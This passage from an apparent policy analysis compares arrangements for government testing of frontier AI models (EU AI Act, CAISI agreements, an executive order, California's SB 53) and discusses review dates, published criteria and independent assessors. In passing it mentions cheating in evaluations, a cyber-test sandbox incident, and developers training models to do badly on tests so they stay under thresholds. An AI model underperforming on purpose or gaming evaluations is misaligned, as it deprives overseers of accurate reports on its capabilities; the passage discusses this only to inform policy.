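New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. If the states' definitions diverge, a company could have to report the same incident in several ways, but each state could learn from the others' mistakes.

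The EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers over frontier models, in provisions separate from those on sandboxes. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

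The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train better models with less computing power. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends technical details without reopening the whole law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can object.

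| Arrangement | Who can end it | Whether thresholds can change | Who sees the results | Whether it can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI or the developer | CAISI had published none by May 2026 | CAISI and the developer | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | The president; a developer can also decline | Yes, the agencies can change them in secret | Cleared officials; the NSA director decides when to share | No |
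| White House Accord | The White House or any signatory | Yes, companies set their own internal standards | The company, its auditor and its board | Only if the company chooses to |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it | Yes, by amendment, with yearly recommendations | The public sees companies' published frameworks; the state receives incident reports | No |
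| EU AI Act, rules for frontier models | The EU's legislators | Yes, by delegated act | Mainly the Commission and the developer | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The last column describes what each arrangement allows, but governments can also act outside these arrangements. In June 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, though its testing order includes no licensing power. A developer that joins a voluntary scheme can't assume that the government will respond only with advice.

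### The case for keeping testing provisional

Testing methods such as METR's and AISI's go out of date faster than legislatures usually act. If a law had prescribed the token budgets of 2025, evaluators a year later would have had to either run tests they knew understated what models could do or pay for both the official test and a better one.

A law could also have made a dangerous practice harder to change, such as the open internet access that AISI allowed in cyber tests until its July incident. AISI could rebuild its testing environment in about two months because no statute described the old design. By contrast, the AI Act took more than three years to enter into force after the Commission proposed it in April 2021.

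Voluntary agreements also let governments begin testing before they know exactly what to require. The British and American institutes published joint tests in 2024, when lawmakers could not have written a sensible legal standard for agents. Lawmakers can now draw on what the institutes learned about elicitation, sandboxes and cheating to write one.

These are strong reasons to keep detailed methods out of legislation, but much weaker reasons to let companies decide whether to be tested at all. A law can require a developer to provide access and leave the choice of tests to an institute that updates them. Binding laws are also less rigid than their critics often suggest. EU legislators moved the AI Act's sandbox deadline less than two years after the Act came into force.

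### The case against

The main risk of a provisional arrangement is that it will lapse when it is most needed. A developer that suspects its model will do badly has more reason than others to skip a voluntary test. Developers may also leave for ordinary reasons. If each of CAISI's five partners has a 90% chance of staying in the scheme each year, independently of the others, the chance that all five remain after three years is 0.9^15, or about 21%. In practice, companies watch one another, so one departure could make the next more likely, while public pressure could keep them all in.

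Governments can withdraw too. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings. The centre's officials now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the centre may gain influence and money from being closer to the president. A firmer legal basis for testing could oblige someone to explain why publication had stopped, though it would not remove political pressure.

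The agreements have survived a change of president, two renamings of the centre and a dispute between the White House and Anthropic, as supporters of voluntary testing might point out. But the public can learn less from an agreement even while it stays in force. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies also set up their own internal evaluations or hire outside evaluators.

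Provisional schemes can also favour established companies. A firm that already has an agreement with CAISI knows the officials and the procedure. Its customers may treat a government test as a sign of quality, as investors may have done with the FCA's sandbox. Under the executive order, trusted partners get the strongest models early, which could give them a commercial advantage as well as time to strengthen their defences. The order sets no public criteria for choosing them.

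This objection is weaker for testing itself than for early access. The developers with the largest budgets build most of the models that need a dangerous-capability test, so an institute with few staff should concentrate on those developers. A small company whose models are far behind the frontier benefits from being left alone. The unfairness would become serious if large customers or government buyers began to require a CAISI test and CAISI had no time to test newcomers' models.

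Close cooperation can also affect evaluators' judgement, as Allen describes in finance. An institute that needs a company's consent for next year's tests has a reason to soften this year's report. The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency services office. These moves show how often the people who design the rules will work for the companies that have to follow them, though they don't show that the report is biased.

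A voluntary scheme can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules allow for the 30 days of government access, and adds that the framework could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Once companies have planned around 30 days, that period may seem natural, although it came from a dispute over competitiveness and not from a study of how long a good test takes. A longer period would then look like a new burden, even if the agencies had evidence that it was needed.

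There is also more pressure to loosen a rule than to tighten it. Delays hurt companies immediately, and companies can explain the harm to officials, while the people a test protects usually don't know that it protected them. The cut from 90 days to 30 fits this pattern. But after the summer's incidents, the administration obtained new promises on audits and published guidance on control incidents, so visible harm can lead to stricter policy. It would be better if evidence from tests could lead to stricter policy before anyone was hurt.

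### Review dates

A review date is the simplest way to keep a provisional rule from becoming permanent out of habit. Under a sunset clause, the rule ends on a set date unless someone renews it, while under a review clause, officials must reconsider the rule but it stays in force meanwhile. A sunset clause protects better against an outdated rule, but it also lets opponents end a useful one by doing nothing.

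Governments could keep the duty to give evaluators access in force until legislators repeal it, but have each specific benchmark, token budget and threshold expire after a set period. If hacking horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. Annual expiry would therefore be reasonable for technical tests, though evaluators would still need to act sooner if a model reached a benchmark's ceiling. An institute could set the replacements, so legislators would not have to meet each time.

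Setting a date achieves little by itself. The Canadian regulators kept sandbox tools in use after platforms had officially left. Someone has to make a decision on that date, based on evidence, and give reasons for it. For a frontier test, the evidence could include how many models the test still distinguishes, how often evaluators found a fault the developer had missed, and what the developer changed as a result. The dates agreed in December for the Accord are deadlines for starting work. The board committees are to review whether companies comply with the Accord, not whether it works.

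### Published criteria

Officials can publish what a test is for without publishing its tasks. For example, they could state that a model qualifies for review if it can take over a company network of a given size without help, while keeping the test network secret. Developers would know what to prepare for, and outsiders could judge whether the threshold was sensible. Everyone would also see when officials changed it.

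Publishing the framework has drawbacks. A developer might train its model to stay just under a known threshold or to do badly on the relevant tasks, and foreign governments would learn something about what American officials fear. A published standard is also harder to change once companies have built their systems around it, though numbered and dated versions would reduce that problem because readers would expect revisions. The first two drawbacks justify leaving out details, but not withholding the whole framework, as the White House was still doing in September.

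### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the executive order. The director of the NSA now both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the standard is faulty, nobody outside has the access needed to notice. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

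These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. This gives them an advantage over evaluators whom a company pays or can refuse to invite back. The agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services.

The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government, because the Defense Department sponsors them. They could catch a technical error in the NSA's benchmark but would be less likely to challenge the department in public, for instance over a decision to withhold results. Pairing them with an assessor that answers to Congress would help, but more people would need clearance to handle secret material.

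The assessors would also need time. The Federation acknowledges that an extra step adds delay and expense, and the government has only 30 days with each model. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark and its threshold between releases, when no developer is waiting. During a test, they could rerun a small sample of tasks and read some of the transcripts. None of this would help with a model whose developer had declined to take part.
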